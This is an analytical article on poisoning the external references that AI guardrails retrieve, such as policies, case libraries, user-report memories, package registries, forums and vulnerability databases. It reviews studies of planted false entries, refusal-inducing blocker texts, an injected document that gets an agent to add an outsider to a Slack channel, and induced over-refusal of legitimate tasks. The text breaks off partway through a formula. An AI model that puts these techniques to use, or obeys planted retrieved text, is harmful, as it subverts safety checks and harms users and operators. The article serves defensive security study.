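# Poisoning the outside references that AI guardrails consult

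## Which outside references do AI guardrails consult, and who can change them?

An AI guardrail is software outside an AI model that allows, blocks or corrects the model's inputs, outputs or tool use. Examples include a hate-speech filter on a chatbot and a check that stops a coding assistant from installing malware. Some guardrails decide entirely from what they learned in training. Others first consult a reference, such as a written policy, a store of past cases, a discussion forum or a database of known security flaws. Consulting a reference lets a guardrail keep up with new rules and threats, but it also gives anyone who can write to that reference some influence over the decision. Someone can abuse this influence through corpus poisoning, which means adding or altering entries in a consulted collection so that later decisions go wrong, without changing the model itself.

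A guidance corpus here means any outside collection of text or records that a guardrail consults when deciding. The scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, retrieved text and checks, may also consult one. Retrieval selects the corpus entries that best match the current case and shows them to the model. Most retrieval software uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The software computes the new case's embedding and picks the entries whose embeddings are closest to it.

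### Verdicts with and without a lookup

A plain classifier needs no outside corpus. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes a common type that computes B(y), the predicted probability that a text y is harmful, and lets y through when B(y) ≤ τ, where τ is a fixed cut-off. For a given text, the verdict depends only on the cut-off and the classifier's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An outsider who wants a different verdict has to disguise the text or tamper with the training.

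Let x be the case being judged, which may be a user's request, a model's reply or an action the model proposes. The plain classifier's decision is G(x). A guardrail with a lookup computes G(x | D), its decision given D, the set of entries retrieved for x. *Membrane* (2026), which describes a guard with a growing store of attack patterns, uses nearly the same notation. The retrieval rule R selects D from the whole corpus C, so D = R(x, C). Changing C can therefore change the verdict even if x, the weights and R stay fixed.

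Designers want guardrails that can be updated without retraining. Rules about acceptable content and behavior "evolve faster than any retraining cycle", according to *LPG* (2026), and *SafePyramid* (2026) describes the ideal as an organization that adapts its guardrail by editing the policy text. In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues at Meta (2024) report that changing their reference library takes minutes to hours, while retraining a model takes several days to weeks.

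Class-RAG consults a library of example prompts labeled "safe" or "unsafe". For each incoming prompt, the system finds the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones, then passes all four, along with the prompt, to a classifier built on Meta's Llama 3 model. The original library held 7,050 examples, each with a short explanation written by a larger language model. On a test set unlike its training data, the guardrail's area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.229, where 1 is perfect. Adding examples from an external library of 1,691 entries raised the score to 0.791 with no retraining. Chen and colleagues took those examples from research datasets, so no stranger contributed to them. But such a large gain from so few entries means that the guardrail depended heavily on its library when classifying unfamiliar material.

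### Policy passages and precedent cases

Two later moderation systems show what the entries in D can be. In the first, they are passages from a rulebook. *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) describes the Contextual Policy Engine, which was built at the company Contextual AI and tested on hate speech. In-house safety experts wrote a detailed policy with definitions, examples and edge cases, and the software split it into chunks. When a post arrives, the retrieval system finds and ranks the most relevant chunks. A component called the orchestrator combines these with the post and a standing instruction. A language model then returns a label (Within Policy or Out of Policy), the category of violation and an explanation that draws on the retrieved passages.

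The developers chose a language model that follows the documents it is given over what it learned in training, so editing the policy changes the engine's decisions. On 3,728 standard test posts, the engine reached an F1 score of 0.988. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that deserve the flag, with recall, the share of violating posts that the system catches.) The team then added Trump voters, furries and homeless people to the policy's list of protected identities. On new posts about these groups, the engine scored 0.972. Llama Guard, a trained classifier from Meta, fell from 0.887 to 0.420 in its hate-speech setting because nobody could add the new rule to it. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.968 in its default setting without any edit, so broad training can sometimes replace a lookup when the aim is to protect more people.

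Removing protection is a cleaner test of who is in control. After Willats and colleagues deleted Trump voters from the list, the engine passed 447 of 460 test posts about them. Of those 460 posts, 354 were attacks it was supposed to catch before the edit. When the team deleted homeless people instead, the engine caught fewer of the attacks on Trump voters, 301 rather than 333, even though Trump voters were still on the list. The team suspects that overlapping definitions in the policy document caused the drop. The policy's owners made these edits honestly, but the engine can't distinguish an honest edit from a malicious one.

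An outsider would need access to the operator's own files to make such a change. Some designs also add a step between the files and the live system. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), applying a policy copies its lists of allowed and blocked intents into a fixed snapshot, so later edits to the source don't change the snapshot. A new policy is first tested in "shadow mode" on a sample of real traffic, without affecting users, and the operator reviews where its decisions differ from those of the current policy.

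The second system retrieves precedents, somewhat as a court does. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, describe a guardrail for the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote. The design also goes by the name Case as Judge. It reaches a verdict in five steps:

1. A model called NoteCap, whose weights stay frozen after one round of training, reduces the post to a structured summary: the suspicious passages word for word, the core claim, the topic, the subtopic and the type of expression.
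2. A second frozen model turns this summary into an embedding, z_x.
3. A search finds the 16 nearest cases in a library of 40,000. Each case i has an embedding z_i, a label such as "safe" or "high-risk", and a similarity threshold τ_i of its own.
4. Case i casts one vote for its label if cos(z_x, z_i) ≥ τ_i, that is, if the post resembles it closely enough. Cases whose risk is only implicit get higher thresholds, so that they vote on near matches alone.
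5. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks a tie. If no case qualifies to vote, the post goes to a human moderator.

Suppose nine of the 16 cases qualify, five labeled high-risk and four safe. CaseLaw then rates the post high-risk from those labels alone, and no language model rereads the cases to check whether the five labels were right. The Contextual Policy Engine, by contrast, has a model that could, in principle, reject an absurd passage.

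Moderators change the policy by relabeling cases. Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women, using a rule change that altered the correct label for 10,000 of them. CaseLaw's precision, averaged over four risk levels, fell from 84.6% to 82.9%, and its recall fell from 83.9% to 82.8%. In the same comparison, Class-RAG's precision fell from 79.5% to 66.0%, and its recall fell from 78.6% to 66.1%.

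It is less clear who can write to this library than who can change the policy text. Twenty senior moderators label the first cases. Reviewers recheck a random tenth of each round, and a batch enters only when agreement exceeds 95%. After launch, the library grows from live traffic. Real posts collect in a holding log, moderators audit a sample, and a batch becomes eligible once at least 95% of the sampled labels prove correct. The public therefore writes the posts that become precedents, while staff control the labels. A batch of 1,000 cases could pass the 95% threshold with about fifty wrong labels. The library can also do harm without any wrong labels. When near-duplicates made up three quarters of the cases, average F1 fell from 83.8% to 69.5%. That experiment involved no attacker; it measured how the voting responds to a poor selection of cases, whatever the cause.

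Users come even closer to writing the reference themselves in LiSA, a guardrail from Google and Seoul National University for AI agents (models that act through tools). Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) turn users' reports of wrong verdicts into general written rules, each of which recommends allowing or refusing. They observe that a single rule shown in the wrong context can lead to a leak of private data or an unsafe action. The system therefore counts the evidence for and against each rule, s and c, and shows the rule to the guardrail only if a pessimistic estimate of its reliability clears a threshold. That estimate is the lower δ-quantile of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution. With δ = 0.05, for example, and no contradicting reports, a rule with one supporting report scores 0.22 and a rule with ten scores 0.76.

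Kim and colleagues found that LiSA held up when 20% of the reported labels were flipped. This is good evidence that it tolerates careless or confused users, but weaker evidence that it withstands people who coordinate their reports, because the formula counts reports regardless of who sent them. Narrower rules for disputed areas don't have to meet the threshold, and the guardrail receives them along with their counts.

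### Three places to interfere

Corpus poisoning differs from two better-known attacks. Training-data poisoning plants material in the data from which a model learns. This changes the model's weights, and so the function G itself, until someone retrains or replaces the model. In prompt injection, an attacker inserts commands into text that a model reads, hoping the model will obey them instead of treating them as information. The commands may arrive in x or in D. Corpus poisoning changes C, and therefore the entries in D, but not the weights. Once the operator deletes the bad entry, the next lookup is clean, but the deletion doesn't undo decisions already carried out.

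The last two can overlap. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogs attack techniques, describes such attacks under retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means feeding retrieved text to a language model. Its entry *RAG Poisoning* says the planted content may include false or misleading information, and may also include prompt injections. A companion entry, *Retrieval Content Crafting*, covers text written so that users' queries will retrieve it, which can work with an injection or alone. Other researchers make similar distinctions under other names. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 36 kinds of failure in AI agents, drawn from a review of 55 studies. It lists knowledge-base poisoning separately from memory poisoning, and puts injected instructions under a third heading, context corruption. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "knowledge corruption".

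A poisoned entry may contain nothing except a false statement, such as a sentence in a forum answer claiming that one software package has replaced another. The sentence contains no command or code and has the same form as thousands of true sentences on the same site, so a filter that searches for hidden instructions will find nothing. Only someone who knows or checks the facts about the two packages can tell that the entry is false.

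Poisoning is also harder to detect because the harm comes later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that when an agent's memory (the notes it keeps between sessions) is poisoned, the poisoning looks like a normal write, the later harm looks like a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both. The same is true of a public corpus, where the harm may come months after the write and the write happens on someone else's server.

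### One package, four references

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add support for an unusual file format, and the agent proposes installing a package that handles it. This proposed installation is x. The agent runs inside a harness, the scaffold that runs its commands and manages its permissions. Before the installation goes ahead, the agent and the checks around it consult a package registry, a documentation page, a forum thread and a vulnerability database. The results make up D.

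Parts of this arrangement are in ordinary use. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) announced that GitHub now checks every new dependency in code from the Claude and Codex agents against its Advisory Database, as it already did for its own Copilot agent. The check is on by default, and if it finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finalizing its proposed change. A separate preview feature lets a coding agent query the same database itself (GitHub, 2026). Other checks run earlier, before the install command executes.

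The registry determines whether the package exists and what code gets installed. A registry is a public catalog from which developers install software by name, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. PyPI publishes new projects without prior approval, some 700 to 800 a day (PyPI, 2026), and relies heavily on outside researchers and users to report malware. When attackers uploaded compromised versions of LiteLLM, a popular library for calling language models, PyPI received the first report after 1 hour and 19 minutes and quarantined the project 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. In that time, users downloaded the compromised versions more than 119,000 times. A check limited to whether the project was real and well established would have approved them.

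npm does some screening at the door. npm's *Threats and Mitigations* explains that the registry can detect and block packages whose names imitate popular ones. It cannot detect the variant in which a public package takes the name of an organization's private one.

The agent relies on documentation for the correct package name and command. A project's maintainers write it, often accepting edits from outsiders, and usually nobody outside the project checks the result. The forum thread provides evidence that other people had this problem and that this package solved it. Anyone with an account can post, and voters, commenters and volunteer moderators correct posts afterward. At least one experimental safety layer, SOSecure, already retrieves Stack Overflow discussions to help a model repair insecure code.

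The vulnerability database, seemingly the most authoritative of the four references, contains both reviewed and unreviewed advisories. Anyone can suggest a change to an advisory, and GitHub's curation team reviews the suggestion. For a "reviewed" advisory, people match the flaw to the right package and check the affected versions against the release history. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) reports that 1,560 reviewed advisories were published in May 2026, more than five times the usual monthly number. Even so, a meaningful share of new advisories waited several weeks for review. In the meantime, any tool that reads the feed can see the unvalidated advisories.

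Help Net Security's *In GitHub's advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others* describes a study of 288,604 advisories from 2019 to 2025, of which about 8% had completed review. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* explains that a curator has already looked at most of the unreviewed entries and found that they affect no package in a supported ecosystem, so the 8% figure overstates the neglect.

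Malware reports follow another route. In July 2026 GitHub's *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026) announced that the database now imports reports from a public repository of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, which collects them from community submissions and automated detectors. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that no human reads each report before publication, because a review queue of several days would favor the attacker. The engineers planned for bad data, including a false report against a legitimate and widely used package. Each entry traces back to the exact upstream change that introduced it, and staff can withdraw a whole batch at once. An import that exceeds a set number of advisories halts and publishes nothing, but a single false report would not trigger that limit.

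The table sets these references beside the moderation corpora.

| Reference | Who can write to it | Who reviews it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation policy (Contextual Policy Engine) | The operator's safety experts | The operator; some designs add a trial on sampled traffic | Which content breaks the rules |
| Case library (CaseLaw) | Moderators set labels; public posts supply later cases | Moderators, by sample, before a batch enters | The label of similar posts |
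| Memory of user reports (LiSA) | Users who report mistakes | A confidence score holds back thinly supported general rules | Whether similar actions go ahead |
| Package registry | Anyone with an account | Some automatic screening; researchers and users after publication | Whether the name exists and what code arrives |
| Documentation page | Maintainers, and contributors whose edits they accept | The maintainers | Which name and command the agent takes as correct |
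| Forum thread | Anyone with an account | Readers and volunteer moderators, after posting | Whether the package looks like an accepted solution |
| Vulnerability database, reviewed advisories | Anyone can suggest; curators publish | GitHub's curators, before publication as reviewed | Whether a version has a known flaw |
| Vulnerability database, malware reports | Community contributors and automated detectors, through OpenSSF | Format checks and a volume cap; no person at GitHub reads each one first | Whether the package counts as hostile |

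A false recommendation in the forum makes a bad package look good, and a false malware report can keep a good package out. The vulnerability database returns nothing for either a harmless package or a malicious one uploaded an hour ago, so a harness that reads "no known problems" as "safe" will treat them the same way.

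## How can one false entry change a guardrail's verdict?

A false entry has no effect while it sits unread in a corpus. It changes a verdict only if three events occur while the guardrail judges a case:

1. R: retrieval selects the entry and passes it on.
2. S: the entry survives any filter between the search and the guardrail.
3. V: the entry turns the verdict into the one the attacker wants.

For an entry that is already in the corpus, the chance of success is the product of three conditional probabilities:

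P(success) = P(R) × P(S | R) × P(V | R, S)

Here P(S | R) is the probability that the entry passes the filter, given that retrieval selected it. P(V | R, S) is the probability that the entry changes the verdict, given that the guardrail reads it. Without a filter, P(S | R) equals 1. Because the factors multiply, a defense that brings any one of them close to zero almost always stops the attack.

### Where each defense acts

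Restrictions on who may write to the corpus keep a false entry out. If one gets in, a ranking rule that favors trusted sources lowers P(R), and a filter that checks the search results lowers P(S | R). *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes such a filter for AI agents' memories. A language model checks whether each retrieved memory is relevant to the current query, and discards any memory that contains an instruction unless its source is trusted.

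P(V | R, S) depends on how much weight the guardrail gives to what it reads. In CaseLaw, each entry counts as one vote. Relabeling one high-risk case as safe would reverse the earlier example's vote of five high-risk to four safe, but not a vote of nine to zero. Requiring several sources to agree also lowers P(V | R, S), because a single entry can no longer decide the verdict.

An entry can reach the model without appearing in the search results. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned agent memories, traces a case in which the search returned 12 facts, none of them poisoned. The software then added seven past episodes linked to those facts, including the poisoned one. A defender who inspected only the main search results would have underestimated P(R).

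An attack called MutedRAG illustrates the separate effects of these factors, though Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, tested it on question-answering systems, not guardrails. The attack plants texts that provoke the answering model into refusing legitimate questions. In one test, the attacker knew the retrieval software, and the corpus held 8.8 million web passages. With Llama 2 (7B) as the answering model, the planted texts caused refusals on 33.5% of all targeted questions and on 77.8% of those for which retrieval had selected a planted text. Dividing the first figure by the second gives P(R), the share of targeted questions for which retrieval selected a planted text, as 43.1%. GPT-4 used the same retriever and corpus, so P(R) was the same, but it refused only 43.4% of the affected questions, and the overall rate fell to 18.7%. Changing the model therefore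 affected only P(V | R, S).

### Harmless text already moves verdicts

Any estimate of P(V | R, S) needs a baseline, because extra text can change a guardrail's verdict even when nobody has tampered with that text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in five guardrails. Three were versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's open-weight models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which the team prompted to act as guardrails.

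The team collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven public test sets. For each query, a keyword search picked five passages from English Wikipedia, and the software combined them with the query as a retrieval system would. Each guardrail then judged the query with and without the passages. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the two verdicts differ:

FR = (number of queries with g(x) ≠ g(x_RAG)) / (number of queries)

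g is the guardrail, x is the query alone, and x_RAG is the query with the passages. The flip rate doesn't use the correct verdicts, so it counts a corrected mistake the same as a new one. She and colleagues therefore also counted how many flips turned a right verdict into a wrong one.

Input guardrails, which judge the user's request, changed their verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those flips were for the worse. Since every query was harmful, each flip for the worse meant that the guardrail let through a request it had previously caught. Output guardrails, which judge the model's reply, changed their verdict in 8.4% of cases, across 54,179 replies from eight models. The replies had no ground-truth labels, so the team labeled 150 of the flips by hand and found that 64% were for the worse. Flip rates varied widely among input guardrails. Llama Guard 4 flipped on 24% of queries,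 and about nine in ten of its flips were for the worse, while the most stable model flipped on about 3%.

One passage was enough to cause most of the instability. As an output guardrail, GPT-oss-20B flipped in 12.4% of cases with a single passage and in 15.5% with eight. The flip rates of the other output guardrails rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points with more passages. In some models, though, extra passages made a larger share of the flips harmful. For Llama Guard 4 judging inputs, the share of flips for the worse rose from 55.1% with one passage to 94.7% with ten. Random passages also caused flips when the guardrails judged inputs, at a lower rate than relevant passages in three guardrails and a higher rate in the other two.

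She and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither helped much. Having GPT-oss-120B reason more before its verdict lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. The smaller GPT-oss model often ran out of tokens while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. Telling the guardrails in a prompt to ignore retrieved passages lowered the flip rate of all five output guardrails and three of the five input guardrails. But in four of the five input guardrails, a larger share of the remaining flips were for the worse.

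The passages in this experiment were ordinary Wikipedia text, supplied as background for the main model, not as guidance for the guardrail. Because none of the text was poisoned, the 10.9% is not an attack success rate. The rate might be higher if an attacker chose the text, or lower if the guardrail were built to weigh retrieved text. Anyone who poisons a corpus and counts changed verdicts should first subtract the changes that clean text would have caused.

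### Planting false memories on purpose

*Membrane*, the guard with a growing store of attack patterns, was tested against deliberate poisoning. Each entry in its store, called a cell, describes one method of disguising a harmful request, the conditions for blocking it, and the conditions for allowing a harmless request that looks similar. When a request arrives, a search ranks the cells by their similarity to it. A language model called the Retrieval Critic then discards cells that don't apply, and the guard reads the remaining cells before giving its verdict.

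The test used HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, along with harmless counterparts. The guard first learned from 80 clean examples. One attacker then controlled only the feedback the guard learns from, so every false cell had to pass through the normal learning process. The other attacker knew the cell format and wrote false cells straight into the store. Each attacker tried to make the guard refuse harmless requests and to make it admit harmful ones, at poison rates of 10% and 20%. Each goal had its own clean baseline.

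| Attacker and poison rate | Goal: refusals. Harmless requests refused | Goal: admissions. Harmful requests admitted | Goal: admissions. Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.8% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| Feedback only, 10% | 10.8% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Feedback only, 20% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Direct writing, 10% | 22.1% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| Direct writing, 20% | 32.1% | 2.1% | 7.5% |
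| Direct writing, unvetted cells at low weight, 10% | 10.0% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Direct writing, unvetted cells at low weight, 20% | 10.8% | 2.1% | 5.8% |

With direct write access, the attacker raised the false refusal rate from 10.8% to 32.1%. The attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests that the guard admitted, never rose above 2.5%. Even the test conditions meant to let harmful requests through mostly produced more refusals of harmless ones. At the 20% rate, the feedback attacker who tried to get harmful requests admitted raised admissions by 0.4 percentage points and false refusals by 4.2 points.

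*Membrane* also reports a retrieval rate and a filter rate. They seem to fit the three-step product, but multiplying them would not give a usable estimate of P(V | R, S) because the retrieval rate, as described, doesn't fit the rise in refusals. In the worst case for refusals, false cells surfaced in 9.2% of bundles, and the critic removed 43.6% of those that surfaced. A bundle is the set of cells, normally five, retrieved for one request. *Membrane* describes the 9.2% as a share of bundles, so false cells could have affected at most 9.2% of requests, yet refusals rose by 21.3 percentage points. A rise that large would be possible if the rate instead counted individual cells, because false ones could then have reached up to 46% of requests (five times 9.2%).

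The filter rate is easier to interpret. Across all the attacks at full weight, the critic removed between 33% and 44% of the false cells that surfaced, so more than half got past it. A rejected cell may still reach the guard, because the guard receives the two highest-ranked candidates if the critic rejects them all.

The remedy that worked acted on P(R). *Membrane* ranks each cell by s × w. The similarity s equals (1 + cos θ)/2, where cos θ compares the embeddings of the cell and the request, and w is the cell's weight, normally 1. When cells of unvetted origin received a weight of 0.1, none of them surfaced and refusals returned to normal. At that weight, an unvetted cell that matches the request perfectly scores only 0.1, while a vetted cell unrelated to the request (cos θ = 0) scores 0.5, so unvetted cells are in effect excluded as long as there are enough vetted cells to fill the bundle.

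A ban also excludes honest cells that nobody has vetted yet, and it requires a reliable record of how each cell arrived. It does not stop the feedback attacker, whose false cells come through the normal learning process and keep the default weight of 1. That attacker had a smaller effect but still raised refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%, which is a problem for a service with many harmless users.

The low admission figures may understate the risk for two reasons. First, the poisoning test probably used requests that are easy for the guard to recognize. Without poisoning, the guard admitted only 2.1% of them, compared with 16.0% to 22.3% of the HarmBench requests disguised by the three most effective methods in *Membrane*'s main evaluation. A false cell might have more influence over a request that is already borderline for the guard. Second, *Membrane* does not test an adaptive attacker who has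 both write access and the guard's own prompt. Such an attacker could target the conditions for allowing requests, which matters because the prompt requires the guard to allow a request that clearly matches a cell's condition for safe actions, even if it otherwise looks dangerous.

### Why refusals can be easier to cause

A second experiment found the same imbalance in a defense for AI agents. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) studied SED (Self-Evolving Defense), which writes its own security rules. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If so, another component writes a rule against it, and SED consults that rule in later tasks.

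The attacker influenced the stored rules indirectly, through a hidden instruction in a document that led the agent to add an outsider to a private Slack channel. SED correctly detected the harm, but the rule it wrote was too broad and treated membership changes in general as suspect. Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 attempts at legitimate membership and invitation tasks. After one poisoned episode it completed 18, or 36%, and in a second batch of runs it completed 52%. Unrelated tasks were unaffected. All 60 later attempts at the original injection failed, so an operator who tracked only blocked attacks would have missed the problem.

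Noor and Jiang also tried five ways of corrupting SED's judgment or memory directly, such as flooding the memory to hide a useful rule, but all five failed. The successful attack works only if the agent follows the hidden instruction, because otherwise SED has nothing to learn from. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 all resisted the instruction. SED can also make mistakes without an attacker, because its judge sometimes marks legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful and the resulting rules block similar work later. Testing each new rule against legitimate requests before saving it reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

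Part of the imbalance arises because a request is answered only if every safety layer allows it. If a poisoned guardrail wrongly labels a harmful request safe, the main model may still refuse to answer, but if it wrongly labels a harmless request unsafe, the request is blocked. This can't explain *Membrane*'s result, because its HarmBench figures measure only the guard's verdict. A likelier explanation is that a harmful request still contains visible evidence of harm, even when a false note describes safe uses. A harmless request seldom contains proof that it is harmless, so there is less evidence to contradict a false warning.

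Attackers who want refusals also have an advantage because a vague warning can cover a whole category of ordinary work, as SED's rule about membership did. An attacker who wants a particular harmful request allowed needs an entry that excuses that request.

*RAR* (Buonocore and Parimbelli, 2025) describes Retrieval Augmented Rejection, a guardrail that uses this power deliberately. It stores decoy documents written to resemble harmful intentions, each carrying a "reject" flag. If a user's query retrieves enough flagged documents, or retrieves one at a high enough rank, the system refuses the query before the main model sees it. No model rereads the documents to check whether the match makes sense, so once retrieval meets the threshold, P(V | R, S) is 1 by design.

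On test questions from HarmfulQA, a public collection, the method blocked 88.8% of unsafe requests, compared with 69.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's built-in refusals and 51.5% for Llama Guard 3. But the method blocked about 26% of safe requests, while Claude blocked 6.7% and Llama Guard 2.2%. Buonocore and Parimbelli attribute this to a cautious threshold, which operators can relax. They also suggest adding or refining harmless documents when the system refuses too much. Anyone who can write to the store can therefore push verdicts in either direction.

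The idea behind the decoys came from research on attacks. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that a single "blocker" document can stop a question-answering system from answering a chosen question, even when the other retrieved documents contain the answer. When the attacker knew the exact question, retrieval selected the blocker more than 97% of the time, and it never selected the blocker for unrelated questions. Shafran and colleagues point out that a refusal is harder to detect than a false answer, because models often decline to answer and a refusal gives the user no claim to check. They also found that models with higher scores on a safety benchmark tended to be easier to block, partly because the attack exploits the same tendency to refuse.

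MutedRAG depends on that tendency even more directly. Suo and colleagues compared it with a version of PoisonedRAG that plants false statements to make a question look unanswerable. On a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, with GPT-4 answering and the same number of planted texts, MutedRAG caused refusals for 79.3% of the targeted questions by provoking the model's trained caution, while the false statements did so for 1.6%. One text could also affect several questions. In one configuration, 785 planted texts surfaced for 3,724 of the 4,232 targets. The number of questions each text reached depended on how similar the questions were, and on the web-passage corpus 2,498 texts surfaced for only 1,987 questions. The planted texts also read unnaturally, so a filter that scores how predictable a text is could catch many of them.

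These results concern text that resembles a threat or a warning, but ordinary text can push a guardrail the other way. She and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia experiment with 1,569 harmless queries from test sets that measure excessive refusal. Input guardrails changed their verdicts in about 14% of cases, but only 33% of those changes were for the worse. Most of the others corrected a mistaken refusal. Together with the harmful queries that guardrails let through, this suggests that encyclopedic prose makes guardrails more likely to judge a request harmless, whether or not it is. An attacker who wants harmful requests admitted may therefore do better with bland, reassuring entries than with ones that explicitly permit the requests, though neither *Membrane* nor Noor and Jiang tested that.

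## What happens when forum answers are wrong or malicious?

On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, users can vote and comment on answers, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Some comments warn of a danger that the answer's author missed. Carnegie Mellon University's SOSecure, the code-repairing guardrail mentioned earlier, relies on those warnings, so strangers wrote its guidance corpus.

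### Repairing code with other people's warnings

Mukherjee and Hellendoorn (2025), in *SOSecure*, built the corpus from a public copy of Stack Overflow dated September 2024. They kept answers that contain code and have at least one comment with a security-related word, such as "vulnerable" or "deprecated". This left 43,338 answers about Python and 2,000 about C. The system works in three steps:

1. A language model generates code for a user.
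2. A keyword search compares this code with the code in the stored answers and picks the closest matches, along with their comment threads.
3. The model gets its own code back with the retrieved discussions and an instruction to fix any security flaws while keeping the code's function. It may leave the code unchanged.

The search matches code because flaws often belong to a particular library, and programs that use the same library share its function names.

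Every experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which is labeled "GPT4" in the results tables. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn used two research collections of flawed code, SALLM and LLMSecEval, and 240 flawed Python samples from LMSys, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The fix rate is the share of flaws that CodeQL, a program that scans code for known weaknesses, no longer finds after the revision.

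| Test set (Python) | No added information | Type of flaw named | Type named and described | Stack Overflow discussions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALLM | 49.1% | 58.5% | 60.4% | 71.7% |
| LLMSecEval | 56.5% | 69.6% | 69.6% | 91.3% |
| LMSys | 37.5% | 45.8% | 63.3% | 96.7% |

The discussions helped more than telling the model what type of flaw to look for, and CodeQL found no new flaws in the revised code. The LMSys result depends heavily on code injection, which accounts for 188 of the 240 samples. SOSecure repaired all 188, and the model without discussions repaired 68. By subtraction, SOSecure repaired 44 of the other 52 samples and the model alone repaired 22, so the discussions helped there too.

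One kind of flaw in the code-injection class involves the debug mode of Flask, a Python web framework, which is convenient during development but dangerous on a public server. In one retrieved discussion, a commenter called leaving the debugger on "extremely useful", yet the model switched it off. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn take this as evidence that SOSecure evaluates forum advice critically. The comment mentions no danger, so the model probably switched the debugger off because of its training and the instruction to look for flaws. Still, the same model with the same instruction missed most of the flaws in this class when it had no discussions to read. A discussion of a setting may help the model notice it even when the advice is bad.

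Old advice was less useful. In one failure, a commenter recommended TLSv1, a protocol for encrypted connections, to replace an older one that attackers had broken. TLSv1 has since become insecure, and the revised code still allowed it. The original code had allowed it too, so the comment did not add the flaw. In another failure, the discussions never mentioned the relevant danger, and the model did not fix it.

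Mukherjee and Hellendoorn did not test hostile comments. The debug-mode case involved one piece of bad advice, apparently well meant, on a subject covered in the model's training, so it provides little evidence about advice written to fool the model. SOSecure selects discussions by keyword and code similarity, without considering votes or the author's history, so a hostile comment could be selected as easily as an honest one. Using a frozen copy of the forum does exclude anything posted after the copy's date.

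### Forum posts that recommended malware

Attackers have used forums to spread malicious packages. Sonatype's *PyPI Crypto-Stealer Targets Windows Users, Revives Malware Campaign* (2024) describes pytoileur, a package that the security company found on PyPI in May 2024. Installing it downloaded Windows programs that spied on the user and stole cryptocurrency. A Stack Overflow account about two days old, "EstAYA G", told people who had asked for debugging help to install pytoileur. Sonatype linked to three of these replies and noted that the package was unrelated to the questions.

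PyPI withdrew one version on May 28, but the uploader published another that did the same thing. The Hacker News (2024), a cybersecurity news site, counted 316 downloads when it published its report. Stack Overflow told the site it had suspended the account and removed content that broke its rules. Nobody has reported how many of the downloads came from people who had read the replies.

A careful reader could have seen that those replies were off topic, but a second campaign that summer was more convincing. Gelb and Zornstein, in *StackExchange Abused to Spread Malicious Python Package That Drains Victims’ Crypto Wallets*, describe how the attackers chose a cryptocurrency trading platform that had no official Python library and published a package under its name. The package looked legitimate but automatically installed a second one, which contained the malware. The attackers had first uploaded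 a harmless version of the second package, then added the malicious code eight days later.

The attackers posted a detailed, apparently helpful answer in a thread with thousands of views on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. One victim lost everything in a cryptocurrency wallet. Another victim's Windows antivirus scan reported no threats while the malware was stealing data.

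A later article in The Hacker News (2024) put total downloads of the campaign's packages at 2,082. The answer and the packages are now gone, but it is unclear when PyPI removed the packages. A guide on the publishing site Medium also mentioned one of the packages, and readers were still asking the guide's author for installation help on July 27. Checkmarx, the company where Gelb and Zornstein worked, said the attacker had not written the guide. A developer looking for a second opinion could therefore have found one that seemed independent.

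The known victims in both cases were human developers, but PromptMink, a campaign aimed at coding agents, also used promotional posts. An agent that read the Stack Exchange answer and then checked the registry would have found that the package existed.

### Thirteen words in a search result

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how planted forum text affects deep-research agents, which split a user's question into many web searches and write a report with citations. These agents are neither guardrails nor code generators, so the results apply to guardrails only by analogy.

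The attack works because different searches keep returning the same pages. Researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as dating apps and canceling internet service, through three open-source agents: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. User-written sites, mainly Reddit, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved. For each agent, at least ten of the 11 topics had a user-written page that came up for two or more questions. An attacker who alters such a page doesn't have to guess how a user will phrase a question.

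The researchers posted nothing online. Their software intercepted search results on the way to the agent. Whenever a chosen page appeared, it added about 13 words promoting a product, business or service that did not exist. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini. The team counted a success when the invented name appeared in the final report:

Pr(M) = Pr(E) × Pr(M | E)

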